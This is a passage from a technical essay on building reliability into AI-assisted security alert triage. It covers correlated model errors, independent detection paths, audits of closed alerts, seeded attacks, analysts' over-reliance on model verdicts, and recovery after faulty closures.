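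Nobody should be able to skip these steps for convenience. Earlier that October, Azure Front Door's protection system had blocked another set of bad data, but the data spread when engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up.

A rollback affects only later alerts, so those that the faulty version closed stay closed until the team reopens them.

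## Second models and independent detection paths

Testing and staged release will let some faults through, so a team may want a second check on each proposed closure, perhaps by another model. The second check helps only if it catches attacks the first one misses and both checks must agree before an alert closes. If each check misses 5% of attacks and either can close an alert by itself, the pair will miss between 5% and 10%, which is no better than one check and probably worse.

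### How shared failures limit a second check

If two checks each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, they both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Reliability engineers adjust such calculations for failures with a common cause, such as bad maintenance that disables two pumps together. The simplest method, the beta factor model, assumes that a share β of each component's failures hits every component at once and that the rest are independent. For two checks with a miss rate of q, the joint miss rate is approximately:

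βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If 60% of failures are shared, the chance that both checks fail is 3% + (2%)², or about 3%. The second check then catches only 39% of the first one's misses, compared with 95% if the two were independent. The 60% is an illustrative assumption and does not come from any triage system.

| Share of failures that are shared | Both of two checks miss | All of three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
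| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 60% | 3.04% | 3.00% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

A third check adds almost nothing when the checks share most of their failures, because it can only reduce the failures that are independent. Even if two checks share only 10% of their failures, their joint miss rate is nearly three times what it would be if all their failures were independent.

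Components that look different can still share a weakness. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a 1998 packing failure at the Sequoyah plant that affected both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. It also warns that components from different manufacturers can have the same design.

### Measuring the overlap between two checks

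The beta factor model is a simplification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a more general formula, which for two triage checks becomes:

joint miss rate = first miss rate × second miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to be hard for both checks, which can happen even when different people build the checks. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The covariance is negative if one check is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then does better than two independent checks.

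Ghanem proposes dividing the observed joint failure rate by the rate expected if the two checks failed independently. Suppose a team runs both checks on 400 known attack alerts, and each check misses 20, including 12 that both miss. If the failures were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be one, so the ratio is 12. The second check misses 60% of the alerts that the first one missed, but with only 20 such alerts, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

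The same measurement works for human reviewers. Ghanem notes that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it.

### Errors that different language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies provide independent checks, using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards. The HuggingFace data covered 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the Helm data covered 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. In the third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

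When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would produce a match one third of the time. On HuggingFace, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

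This 60% measures how often two models agree once both are wrong, whereas the β in the calculation above depends on how often they are wrong about the same cases. Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. If both miss five of the same questions and choose the same wrong answer on three, their agreement is 60%, but only 10% of each model's errors overlap. If both miss 40 of the same questions and agree on 24, their agreement is still 60%, but the overlap is 80%. In triage, the only wrong verdict on an attack alert is to close it, so two models that are both wrong about an attack always agree.

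Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure closer to β. It is how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases where at least one is wrong. They tried to predict this for 38 models from unrelated writing samples, by collecting each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressing pairs of responses together. Two texts with similar patterns compress into a smaller file.

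Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose writing had less structure in common shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks, after correcting for how often each character appeared. Agreement beyond chance fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22, and they did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable. A triage team could use the method to shortlist a second model, but would still have to measure how often both models fail on the same attack alerts.

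How a team combines the models' verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. Triage software can avoid losing a lone correct escalation by keeping an alert open if any model escalates it, but this produces more false alarms. If two models each escalate 1% of 100,000 harmless alerts, analysts receive between 1,000 and 2,000 of them.

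*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all generated by one model. One review by that model in a fresh session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, was no better a reviewer than the original model.

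### Several models from one set of data

A company that trains its own triage models could train several and hope that they make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when this works. Some errors depend on chance in training, and retraining with fresh randomness may avoid them. The researchers prove that, for a class of stable training methods, the probability that every model fails on such a case falls exponentially with the number of models.

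Other errors arise because the training data contain no examples of a certain kind, and all the models may then fail together, however many the company trains. If one type of attack makes up one in 1,000 labelled alerts, a random set of 1,208 alerts, the number in Canale's training data, has a 30% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 4,600 alerts. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained a web-request detector ten times without path traversal attacks, and every version missed at least 19% of those attacks.

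### A second reading or different evidence

Two models that review the same alert share its evidence as well as similar training. If an intruder has planted a false explanation, both models receive it, and if a log search fails, both receive the same empty result. If an exclusion has blocked the alert altogether, the second model doesn't receive it either.

In the earlier backup example, an intruder copied files from 12 laptops with a program whose filename the company had excluded. A network sensor could still have recorded the laptops sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address. Hiding the transfer is harder than renaming a program, since the intruder might have to send the files slowly or through a service the company already uses.

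Independence between checks can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the first check misses 5% of attacks. A second model that also misses 5%, including 60% of those the first check misses, would leave about 3% of attacks undetected. A network check that misses 40% of attacks, but independently of the first check, would leave 5% × 40% = 2%. The network check would be the better addition even though it misses eight times as many attacks by itself as the second model.

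In Canale's simulated company, attacks often remained detectable after Gemini 4 wrongly closed an alert, because alerts about other accounts or machines stayed open. His system creates these alerts by linking people, devices and services that appear together in the logs. A signal about one adds 40% of its weight to the risk scores of those linked to it, except through items with more than 150 links.

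For example, suppose five machines linked to one account each produce a signal of weight 0.6 within a few minutes. No signal alone reaches the alert threshold of 0.7. But each signal also adds a weight of 0.24 to the account, and together the five raise the account's score to 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 0.75, so the system can raise an alert about the account.

To measure the effect of the links, Canale removed them and kept the same signals and the same limit of ten false positives a day. With the links, the system detected 81% of attacks that left traces in two or more layers of the company's systems, compared with 62% without them. For attacks confined to one layer, the rates were closer, at 66% with the links and 63% without.

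These linked alerts are only partly independent, because two of them can rest on the same signal and the same model judges both. They also create more work. Before triage, the system with links raised 19 false positives a day instead of 11 at its normal settings. In the complete pipeline, analysts opened 4.3 case files for each detected attack, compared with 2.2 when the system did not spread risk through links.

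### Risk-based alerting

Canale's scoring resembles risk-based alerting, a method that many security teams already use. The software gives each alert a risk score and adds up the scores for each user or machine. An analyst receives a case only when the total passes a threshold. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in a day could mean that an intruder is stealing data.

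Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic evaluation. They scored alerts on five signs of an attack:

- a high severity level
- many alerts on one machine in a short time
- several different kinds of alert close together
- a kind of alert that rarely occurs
- alerts that do not follow a regular schedule

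They tested the scores on eight datasets, one from a real company with a simulated attack and seven from test networks. To avoid tuning the scores on the data used to test them, they set the weights for each dataset using the other seven. On average, the combined score ranked a random attack alert above a random harmless one 92% of the time, compared with 87% for variety within an hour, the best single sign, and 72% for severity alone. Rarity and irregular timing were not significantly better than chance by themselves.

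The two datasets where attack alerts were rarest are the most relevant to an ordinary SOC. In one, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from attacks, and 43 of those ranked in the top 10%, where ranking by severity would have put about 29. In the other, the combined score put 50 of 51 attack alerts in the top 10%, compared with about eight for severity.

The best version scores each alert using the alerts before and after it, so it has to wait about half an hour for its one-hour window to fill. When it used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%, barely above the 72% for severity. A team that needs immediate decisions would therefore benefit much less from the method.

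An attacker can also space out the steps of an attack so that the resulting alerts fall in different time windows. Uetz and colleagues note that this is harder than it sounds, because a single step often triggers several rules at once.

Risk-based alerting makes the outcome less dependent on the verdict about any one alert, but it still relies on shared decisions about weights, time windows and the threshold. If the risk total omits alerts that the triage model has closed, a wrongful closure weakens the second path too, so the software should count alerts before the model triages them. Even then, activity covered by an exclusion adds nothing to the total.

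The evaluation used datasets that each contained alerts from only one detection system, so it did not test whether combining network alerts with alerts from individual machines improves protection.

### One log source or identity table behind both paths

Two detection paths that look separate can still depend on the same supply of data. Suppose each path independently misses 5% of attacks when its logs arrive. If both get their logs through one collector that is down 1% of the time, and neither path can see an attack during an outage, the joint miss rate rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%. A more accurate model on either path cannot bring that rate below 1%.

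Canale tested the effect of losing a whole layer of logs. Without records of what programs do while they run, one of his detection systems found 28% of attacks instead of 72%. Removing performance and monitoring records, which made up 14% of all log events, made no measurable difference. A team therefore cannot judge how much it depends on a source by counting that source's records.

Identity tables are a less obvious shared dependency. A record from a laptop may name the device, while a record from a cloud service names only the account, so the software needs an identity table to connect them. When Canale removed the list of devices, his system treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated, each with half the evidence, and raised 64% more false positives. A wrong entry could be worse than a missing one because it would add the evidence to another person's score.

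With real data, there can be even less to combine. The login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory come from a single source and have no identity tables. On these records, Canale's systems found activity from a staged attack only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day, in an alert that covered 19 of 169 cases.

### Many organisations with one vendor

The same reasoning applies across organisations. If a thousand companies use one vendor's triage model with the same settings, and the model always closes alerts for a certain type of attack, that attack is hidden at all of them, whereas a thousand unrelated systems would rarely all fail at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses financial firms in the United Kingdom, adds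 that individual firms cannot see this shared dependency or remove it with their own controls.

Choosing a second model from a different vendor may do little to reduce shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed in their errors only about 2 percentage points more than two from different companies on Helm, and about 7 points more on HuggingFace. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

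| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer | Measured on exam questions |
| A faulty security update can disrupt many organisations at once | Observed in CrowdStrike's 2024 outage |
| The same added text can get many malicious files past one vendor's model | Demonstrated in tests of Cylance's antivirus product |
| Triage models from different vendors wrongly close the same attack alerts | Inferred from other tasks |
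| One attack could stay hidden at most customers of a triage vendor | Inferred, and less likely if customers use different rules, logs and limits |

Research on other industries supports the inference only by analogy. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, found that misleading information caused synchronised failures, and concluded that adding models from more providers does not address the main cause.

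*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that reliance on a single algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose, and that a comparison with crop disease is not enough to condemn it. The paper considers concerns such as unfair exclusion and people gaming the system, but the danger is probably greater in security, where attackers look for a blind spot they can use repeatedly. However, if the best vendor misses 2% of attacks and three others each miss 6%, dividing customers equally among the four raises the average miss rate from 2% to 5%. A single company may do better to keep the most accurate model and add a detection path that uses different evidence.

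## Finding silenced detections and reopening closed alerts

A separate detection path can expose an attack whose alerts the triage software has closed, but a team cannot rely on that because a wrongful closure rarely causes visible trouble. Analysts complain the same evening if backup software sets off 300 false alarms, but if triage software closes 12 alerts about stolen files, nobody knows anything is wrong and the shorter queue looks like an improvement.

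Victims often learn of an intrusion from somebody else. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of its 2025 investigations. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases and the attackers in 14%. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median time from break-in to discovery of 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered.

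### How a system confirms its own mistakes

When a triage system learns from past decisions, one wrongly closed alert can become evidence for wrongly closing another. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a similar problem in fraud detection. A bank that blocks a new account never learns whether the applicant was a fraudster, so later models are trained on the earlier model's prediction as if it were fact. In triage, the unverified cases are the alerts that the software closes.

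Suppose a model closes alerts when it is more than 85% confident that they are harmless, and it is 86% confident about a certain kind of attack alert. It closes 30 of them, and all 30 enter the training data as harmless examples. The next version trains on those examples, so its confidence may rise to 95%. Raising the threshold to 90% would then not prevent the closures. If the team calculates the miss rate from the same records, these closures count as correct.

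Feedback can still improve a system when people supply the labels. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) compared a fixed model with one retrained daily on the results of investigations. Both were built to detect reverse shells, in which a compromised machine connects out to an attacker and takes commands. After a 180-day warm-up, the retrained model found all 43 cases that the fixed model found and ten more, with 77 fewer false alarms. The researchers gave a set of synthetic examples as much weight as the feedback, which probably limited how far the feedback could skew the model. The comparison does not count attacks that both models missed.

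Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed triage results back into detection rules without gradually suppressing too much or letting attackers create blind spots.

### Audits of closed alerts

The simplest check is to have analysts read a random sample of closed alerts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends this kind of manual check because reliable labels are often unavailable in security. Random sampling works poorly when attacks are rare. If 0.01% of closed alerts came from attacks, analysts would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance that the sample included at least one attack alert, by the earlier 3/n approximation. That would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per alert, or just over four years at 20 alerts a day.

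An audit finds more silenced detections if it samples a fixed number of closures from each shared decision, such as a suppression rule, than if it samples all closures at random. Suppose a SOC has 100 suppression rules, and one of them makes only 0.1% of all closures, but 5% of the alerts it closes come from attacks. A random audit of 1,000 closures would include about one from that rule and have a 5% chance of including one of its attack alerts. Taking ten closures from each rule would also give a sample of 1,000 but raise that chance to 40%, and taking 59 from each would raise it to 95%.

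Sampling closed alerts by group only helps if the team groups them by the decision that is at fault. If a new model version has started to close one rare kind of alert, a sample grouped by suppression rule may contain none of those alerts. An audit of closed alerts also cannot find anything that an exclusion has hidden.

Reviewers can also focus on the closures most likely to be wrong. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide cases into groups and pick suspicious cases more often within each group. To keep this from skewing the estimated error rate, they give less weight to errors on cases that were more likely to be picked. An error on a case with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much.

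In one test, on handwritten digits that a model misread 1% of the time, this method needed 100 labels to reach a precision that would have taken about 900 with random sampling. The gain was smaller in other tests, and on a second set of digits the researchers did better when they favoured suspicious cases without dividing them into groups. The lowest error rate they tested was 0.44%, 44 times the 0.01% in the audit example.

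How an audit defines suspicious closures matters more in triage than in digit recognition. If the audit favours closures the model was unsure about, it will seldom pick an attack that the model closed with 99% confidence. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) adapts the selection after each batch of labels, which can correct a poor first guess, but only once reviewers have found some errors. A team could rank closures by a score from a different system and reserve part of the sample for random picks.

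### Seeded attacks

A seeded attack tests the whole path from log record to analyst, including any exclusions. If a rule hides 30% of the variants of one technique, nine independent tests have a 96% chance (1 − 0.7⁹) of revealing the fault. For at least a 95% chance, the team needs five tests if the rule hides half of the variants and 29 if it hides 10%. A team that runs one test a week would take 3.3 weeks on average to discover a rule that hides 30%.

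Nine tests are far less work than 30,000 reviews, but they cover only one technique, and a hundred techniques would require 900 tests. The tests must also differ in ways that could affect the rule's result. Running the same command nine times amounts to one test, and running nine different commands from one laptop will not reveal an exclusion for a particular server. The biggest gap is that the tests miss any variant nobody thinks to imitate.

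If the team always uses the same test account, the model may learn to recognise it, and the test will no longer show how the model treats a real intruder. If analysts close the seeded alerts as harmless and the system trains on those closures, it will learn to close alerts about real attacks, so the team should keep seeded alerts out of the training data.

### Alarms for detection rules that fall silent

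Software can check whether a detection rule has stopped raising alerts. If a rule raises an average of λ alerts a day and the alerts arrive independently, the chance of none in d days is e^(−λd). A rule that averages four alerts a month therefore has a 1.8% chance of raising none in a given month even when it is working properly. A SOC with 200 such rules would see three or four of them go silent in an average month without any fault.

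To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% per rule, the software has to wait 6.9/λ days without an alert before it flags a rule as silent, where λ is the rule's average number of alerts per day. That is 52 days for the rule with four alerts a month, half an hour for one with a steady 300 a day, and almost seven years for one that fires once a year. Only seeded attacks can check a rule that fires so rarely in time.

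Some faults are easier to find because the software logs them. Once a customer turns on monitoring, Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, logs every run of a detection rule, according to Microsoft's *Monitor the health and audit the integrity of your analytics rules*. If a scheduled run fails, Sentinel retries it up to five times and skips that stretch of time only if all six attempts fail. The logs also record which rules Sentinel has disabled, who changed a rule, and the rule's settings before and after the change. Sentinel can separately track whether each data source is still delivering records, according to Microsoft's *Monitor the health of your data connectors*.

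Sentinel logs a rule's run as a success if the query worked, even if it found too few events to raise an alert. A rule with an exclusion so broad that it hides real attacks would therefore still be logged as running successfully.

Partial silence is also hard to notice. If 12 alerts vanish from a daily total of 312, the drop is less than 4%, and random variation alone would typically move the total by about 18. If the triage model closes alerts after the rule has raised them, the number raised does not change. The software should therefore also count how many of each rule's alerts reach a person.

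### Searching stored logs again

A team can also search old logs for newly learned signs of an attack, such as an address that another victim has reported. Because the search uses the original records, earlier closures and exclusions do not affect it. In 2023 a state-linked group stole more than 60,000 emails from the US State Department through Microsoft's hosted email service. Cybersecurity Dive reports that federal officials discovered the attack by reviewing their logs and then notified Microsoft.

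These searches find only what someone knows to look for, and only if it was logged and the record still exists. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents failed to log four kinds of administrative action for about four weeks in 2025. Microsoft fixed this after the researchers reported it, but logging later became unreliable again for two of the four. Teams should therefore keep testing a logging fix after they first confirm that it works.

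The filename exclusion in the earlier backup example shows how differently the four methods perform on the same fault:

| Method | Would it have exposed the exclusion? |
|---|---|
| Audit of closed alerts | No, because the exclusion left no alerts to sample |
| Seeded attack | Yes, if the imitation used the excluded filename |
| Silent-rule alarm | Only in March, when the analyst expected the rule to go quiet |
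| Search of stored logs | Yes, until the records of the June theft expired at the end of August |

A fifth check, having the software count the events that each exclusion removed, would have worked better than any of these. The count for this exclusion would have fallen from 300 an evening to zero in January, when the company uninstalled the backup software, showing that the exclusion was obsolete. In June the count would have jumped to 12.

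### Reviewers who trust the model

Audits depend on people who can recognise a wrongly closed alert. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about language models in SOCs. In almost all the interviews, practitioners gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because it could cause missed attacks.

The participants blamed people more than models, citing inexperience, time pressure, fatigue, and a weaker sense of responsibility when the decision is shared with software. One SOC manager described analysts gradually skipping more reviews because the model had been right so far, until it was making decisions without anyone having agreed to that. Many participants wanted to see the model's reasoning so that they could check it, but others warned that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong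 answer and so earn more trust than it deserves.

These are opinions, not measured errors, and participants were rating over-reliance from a list of five risks that the interviewers gave them. But experiments outside security also support the concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Reopening an alert should therefore be as easy as approving its closure. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks in 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Training may explain the difference, although cadets also differ from the public in other ways.

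### The trial of Microsoft's phishing agent

The best direct evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The agent judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious, and the product closes those the agent considers harmless without showing them to an analyst.

Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent. Another received the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious listed first. A third received the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent was involved.

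The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two false verdicts in each queue, marking one malicious email as harmless and one harmless email as malicious, both with plausible reasons. Analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Email and verdict | Wrong answers from analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong answers from analysts without the agent |
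|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct verdict | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correct verdict | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, planted "malicious" verdict | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, planted "harmless" verdict | 46% | 17% |

The second and fourth differences were statistically significant. The agent's verdict prevented many false alarms when it correctly called an email harmless, but when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack. Queue order may explain part of that gap, because these analysts always saw the misjudged email after the ones marked malicious.

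In Bono's study, analysts recognised 54% of the planted attacks even when the agent had wrongly told them the emails were harmless. Automatic closure would have missed all of these attacks. Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reading emails the agent has called harmless, since they mostly agree with it, but this understates what they caught.

According to Bono, the agent's recall in Microsoft's internal measurements is close to 80%, so it misses about one malicious email in five. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious. Of 1,000 reports, the agent would close about 881, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts who rechecked all 881 and saw the agent's verdicts would find about 13 of those 24. The trial's results imply that they would spend just under two minutes per email, which adds up to 26 hours, or two hours for each malicious email found.

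There is still a strong case for closing alerts automatically. In a scenario where the agent was 80% accurate and a higher share of email was malicious, analysts with the agent found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Bono's headline figure of 6.5 times assumes an agent that makes no mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. In triage, the software could hide the model's verdict and summary until the reviewer records an answer, then reveal them and let the reviewer reconsider.

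Hiding the agent's verdict on every alert would create a lot of extra work. If analysts read the same 881 closed emails without the verdicts, they would find about 20 of the 24 malicious ones instead of 13. But at the error rates in the trial, they would also wrongly flag about 300 harmless emails instead of 120. Hiding the verdict on a random share of cases makes more sense. The team can then measure over-reliance directly by comparing how often reviewers catch seeded attacks with and without the verdict.

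If a batch contains only closed alerts, reviewers know that the model classified them as harmless, so hiding the verdicts does not help. The team should therefore mix closed alerts with alerts that the model escalated and with seeded attacks.

The error rates also mean that a random audit must be larger. If reviewers miss 17% of the attack alerts they read, they need to read about 36,000 closures, rather than 30,000, for a 95% chance of recognising at least one attack. If they miss 46%, they need to read about 55,000. These figures assume that the error rates for phishing emails apply to other alerts.

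Frequent agreement with a model does not prove over-reliance. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC and built an AI assistant there. When analysts used the assistant on a case, they reused its output in the closing report more than 90% of the time. The assistant presented evidence as analysts would have collected it themselves, with screenshots of each lookup, so it was easy to check. The high rate could mean that analysts checked good work and accepted it, or that they stopped checking. Distinguishing the two requires cases with a known answer.

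### Microsoft's lost security logs

Microsoft's loss of customers' security logs in September 2024 shows how one fault can remove evidence from several products, even when no AI is involved. A bug fix in the service that collects logs exposed an unrelated bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring agents, the programs that upload log records. Some of these agents stopped uploading from about 23:00 UTC on 2 September.

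CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks* reports that some of the data was unrecoverable because the agents kept collecting records and storing them locally, where new records overwrote the oldest if storage filled up before a restart. Microsoft's workaround of periodic restarts was only partly effective, and some services had gaps until 3 October.

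The fault affected sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and alerts in Sentinel, among other data. Help Net Security notes that incomplete Entra records also reached Purview and Defender for Cloud. A customer who used several of these products to check one another would have had gaps in all of them.

Customers had little reason to suspect a problem, because every service stayed online. In a notice quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* (2024), Microsoft warned customers that the gaps might have affected their ability to detect threats and generate alerts. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed everyone affected, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and had not been told. There is no evidence that an attacker benefited, but investigators would have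 needed the missing records to find out.

A shorter outage can still affect many customers. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) reports that a background task stopped in January 2026, interrupting some of the Microsoft 365 monitoring in the security company's managed detection service for 56 hours. Microsoft's built-in alerts kept working, so customers still had some protection.

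### Reopening what a faulty decision closed

Once a team finds a faulty decision, it has to find the attacks that the decision has already hidden. This is practical only if the software kept a record of each closure:

| Record | Use during a repair |
|---|---|
| Versions of the detection rule, suppression rule and threshold | Retrieve every alert that a faulty rule or setting closed |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and stored feedback | Retrieve every alert that a faulty model closed |
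| Evidence that the model received | Judge the alert again after the original logs have expired |
| Time, verdict and confidence | Narrow the search and compare the old verdict with the new one |
| Whether a person checked the closure, and whether they saw the verdict first | Separate checked labels from unchecked ones |

Existing tools store much of this. Banstola and colleagues' assistant logs its instructions and their version, the model's responses, each lookup, the evidence and the time. According to Microsoft's documentation, Sentinel's health records include the rule's identifier and alert threshold.

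Suppose a seeded attack exposes the faulty rule from the earlier example after it has closed 2,000 alerts a day for 30 days. The repair could then proceed as follows:

1. Stop the rule, or restore the previous version if the fault lies in a release. Save a copy of the faulty version and suspend the automatic deletion of logs, because the oldest evidence may expire that night.
2. Retrieve all 60,000 alerts that the rule closed. If the closure records do not name the rule and the SOC closes 30,000 alerts a day, the team would have to search 900,000. For an exclusion, run the detection rule without it on the stored logs.
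3. Score the alerts again with a different method, preferably one that uses other evidence. The model that closed them would probably repeat its mistakes.
4. Investigate the most dangerous cases first, such as those that involve administrators' accounts, important servers or several signs of attack on one machine.
5. Correct the training labels. Alerts that nobody has checked should count as unknown, not harmless, and the team should also rebuild any escalation rates, baselines or stored notes that used them.

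Reading all 60,000 alerts at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours. In the earlier example, six of them on average came from attacks. A second method that flags 90% of attack alerts and 1% of harmless ones would leave about 605 to read, which would take about 50 hours. It would still miss an average of 0.6 of the six attack alerts, so the team should also audit a sample of the alerts it didn't flag.

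If the team finds a real attack, reopening its alerts is only the first step, because the intruder may have had weeks to steal passwords and reach other machines. Those actions may have raised alerts under different rules, or no alerts at all.

### When the evidence has expired

Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. In Kutscher's figures, espionage intruders stay hidden for a median of 122 days. After an intrusion of that length, the first 32 days of records are gone when the investigation begins. In a series of intrusions that used BRICKSTORM malware, the attackers stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. Mandiant often could not establish how they had got in, because the records of the break-in no longer existed.

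Large security companies also lack logs they later need. The group behind the State Department theft had used a stolen Microsoft signing key. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft could give only the most probable explanation of how the group got the key, because it had not kept the logs that would have contained specific evidence.

Microsoft later extended the default retention period for some customers' audit logs from 90 to 180 days. That would cover an espionage case of median length, but half of such cases last longer. Longer retention costs money and keeps sensitive data about employees for longer. A cheaper option is to store the evidence behind each closure for a year or more and delete the bulk of the logs sooner, although this leaves no long-term record of activity that never raised an alert.

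A team may save money by discarding noisy records before they reach the SIEM, but this is worse than keeping them for a short time. If the company in the backup example had discarded every record of the excluded filename, a search on the morning after the theft would have found no trace of the program. A daily count for each machine, account and program takes up far less space than the full records. Even in October, these counts would have shown that 12 laptops had run a program with that name more than four months after the company uninstalled the backup software.
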